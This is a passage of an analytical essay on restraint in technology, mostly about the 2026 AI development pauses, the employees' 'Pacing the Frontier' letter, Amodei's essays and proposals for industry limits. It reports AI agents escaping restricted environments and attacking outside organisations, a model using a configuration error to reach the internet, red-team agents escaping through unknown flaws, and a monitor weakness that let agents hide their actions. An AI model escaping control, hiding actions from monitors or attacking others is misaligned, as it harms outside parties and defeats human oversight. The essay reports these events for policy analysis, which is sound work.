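Counting the known cases understates how often restraint succeeds, because an idea that a funding committee turned down is easier to forget than a technology that people still use. Suppose that 100 tempting technologies have been feasible, and that people developed 60 and abandoned 40. If historians know about all 60 but only 10 of the abandoned ones, they will conclude that people develop 86% of tempting technologies (60 of 70), when the true figure is 60%.

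Ogburn and Thomas's list has the same problem in a stronger form, because it contains only inventions that somebody made and so could never include one that everybody decided against. Barnett and colleagues also chose cases that suit their argument, such as Britain's failure to stop the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century. Grace looked for cases of restraint instead. AI Impacts tried to reduce the problem by asking whether people had strong incentives to develop each technology, because otherwise the list would fill up with things nobody much wanted.

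Counting the valuable technologies that were held back requires guessing what they would have been worth. We have no results from medical trials that nobody ran, and we don't know what theorems a cloned genius would have proved. Someone who thinks that valuable technologies always arrive can therefore say that these would have disappointed us, while someone who thinks that restraint is common can say that they would have been wonderful.

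Secrecy can make restraint look more successful than it was. A researcher making a list like this in 1985 could have counted the ban on biological weapons as a major success, even though thousands of people at Biopreparat were working on anthrax and smallpox at the time.

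## What happened when AI developers tried to slow down

A list of recent pauses in AI development could mislead people in the same way, because most of what outsiders know about the pauses comes from the companies that paused. Still, those companies published dates and reasons, so people can use 2026 to study attempts to restrain a technology while it is improving quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that companies were testing escaped their restricted environments and attacked outside organisations, and many people who build such systems began to argue for slowing down.

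### What the employees asked for

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier", where "frontier" means the most capable AI models. More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories began by agreeing that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that nobody can guarantee one, so they all rejected the claim that utopia is inevitable.

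Employees of frontier AI labs wrote an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking for the option to slow down later, which people could support even if they thought a slowdown would be premature. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found it too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close the bridge.

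In an early count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. About 96% of the three companies' combined staff hadn't signed, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed and how many were just busy. Mowshowitz notes that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed.

The signatories turned to the government because they thought competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the fish farmers' choice about their filters. Investors also have a lot to lose, since about 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

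OpenAI was already slowing down alone when the letter came out, so the dilemma does not always stop a company from doing so.

### OpenAI's pauses

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then moved the jobs one by one into more secure environments. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required, and told the White House about the delay.

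In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although smaller ones continued.

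The hold didn't last much longer. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra did meet its "Critical" threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI saw this as a reason to strengthen safeguards before release rather than abandon the model.

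A wider pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape. They succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

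The pause led to specific repairs, but outsiders can't tell whether they were enough. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't checked.

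OpenAI says its security work caused great cost and delay to its research. It gives no total, but says monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If both had to share a fixed amount of computing power, OpenAI could do only about 83% as much of that work as before (100/120). Over a year, a permanent 17% loss would slow this part of the research more than a two-week halt, which would take up about 4% of the year. The real loss is probably smaller because OpenAI can buy more computers.

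OpenAI also moved safety and alignment research into the secure environments first, so that research could restart before much of the other work on Astra. This is an example of steering, in the sense used earlier, at the scale of one company.

### Amodei's case for going slower

In 2025 Amodei described AI as a bus that people could steer but not stop. On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies also had to slow it down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The other was the July incident, after which Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the ones in that incident, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

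Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying alignment with them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now study such behaviour in current models. He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His judgement is informed, but nobody has measured how quickly the risk falls with time, and a company could waste the extra year.

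He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators, such as METR's, continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether the company is keeping its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify them.

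Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI later did the same. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

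Amodei never proposed a halt. Punto Informatico notes that Anthropic, like its competitors, kept announcing more powerful models after his essay.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security projects, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, because OpenAI had little choice but to stop and investigate after its agents attacked someone.

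| What the company held back | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Resumed with more monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | A large run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Resumed on 1 October |
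| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | Planned for January 2027 |

These cases refute the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to slow down alone. Two leading companies held back important work, for periods ranging from 11 days to about six weeks, and neither collapsed. Anthropic listed on the stock market during its delay. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough to restart.

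In the November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want a pause in every country, because the argument about authoritarian states wouldn't apply to it. Amodei also rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the chance depends on what developers and governments do.

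### How much a pause delays the frontier

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is substantial for Anthropic, but its effect on the field depends on how close the next company is.

Suppose the leading company is four weeks ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six weeks. The rival carries on and reaches the leader's next milestone four weeks later than the leader would have. The pause has cost the leader six weeks and delayed the frontier by four. With a lead of twelve weeks, the same pause would delay the frontier by the full six. In general:

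delay to the frontier = the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter

If a company that isn't in the lead pauses, the frontier doesn't move any later at all.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If every American company paused for two years while Chinese companies kept their present pace, more advanced models would arrive only 6 to 12 months late, and China would then be ahead. The extra "year or two" that Amodei wants is therefore at least as long as the American lead. To get two years, the United States would need to widen its lead, perhaps with the chip export controls he supports, or persuade China to slow down too.

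This assumes that the followers' speed doesn't depend on the leader. If they partly learn from the leader's models and published methods, a pause by the leader would slow them too. Mowshowitz suspects that Chinese companies would find it hard to advance the frontier much on their own, in which case American companies could pause for longer than Amodei thinks without losing their lead.

None of the pauses in 2026 was long enough to show up clearly in a graph of AI capabilities. OpenAI's two halts in training add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. If the best model's score on an index rose by 10 points a year, losing 25 days would lower the score by 0.7 points, and losing six weeks by about 1.2. New models come out at irregular intervals and some are much bigger improvements than others, so nobody could reliably tell a gap of that size from chance. Anthropic's delay also can't affect the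 index until the date when the postponed model would have come out.

A two-year halt across the industry would be easy to see, because the score would stop rising and end up 20 points below the old trend. Nothing like that has happened. The steady stream of new models after September is weak evidence about whether people could stop AI progress, because the largest companies weren't trying to stop it in those weeks.

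Anthropic has also adopted a rule that might add up over time. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. For a law, Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company needs 90 days to turn one model into a better one and can't start without the newest model. (The 90 days are invented.)

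| Wait after each model | Days per generation | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 4.1 |
| 14 days | 104 | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 150 | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 180 | 2.0 |

The longest wait would halve the rate at which new models replace old ones, though researchers could do some of the work with the previous model while they waited. If AI learned to build its successor in a week, even the 14-day wait would cut the pace by two thirds. The rule therefore slows self-improvement most when it is fast, which is when Amodei thinks it is dangerous.

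### Who would set the pace

Governments reached only limited agreements in the autumn. Amodei mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement which recommends steps like his embedded evaluators across the industry. He also welcomes American moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. As he describes them, neither limits how fast anyone may develop AI. A hotline could still help, since governments that can't tell each other about an accident are unlikely to agree to limit the pace of development.

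Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the two would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they complained that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

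They suggest measuring capability partly by "perplexity", which reflects how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. Its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4, so on average it is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Developers might agree, for example, not to go below a set perplexity until they can show that they can monitor what their models do.

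The measure has problems as a basis for an agreement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the idea on 22 November, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Perplexity also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without exceeding the limit. Altman and Brockman also don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

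Companies that agree among themselves to slow down might also break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. A pact to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) are already advising companies on how to reduce the risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

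In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies decide at all. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they hindered the company. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Without that backing, he argues, evaluators would work among people who earn several times as much, and many would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

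"Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," Karpf writes, because regulation changes what companies can profit from. His objection has become less damaging to Amodei since September. In the November essay, Amodei asks for a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders would test new models, and regulators could block their training or release. But Anthropic would strongly influence the details of any law it helped design.

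Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. The new Congress, with its Democratic majority, is more likely to pass some kind of AI law, according to Punto Informatico, but President Trump could veto it. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him, and the law still wouldn't bind a company in China.
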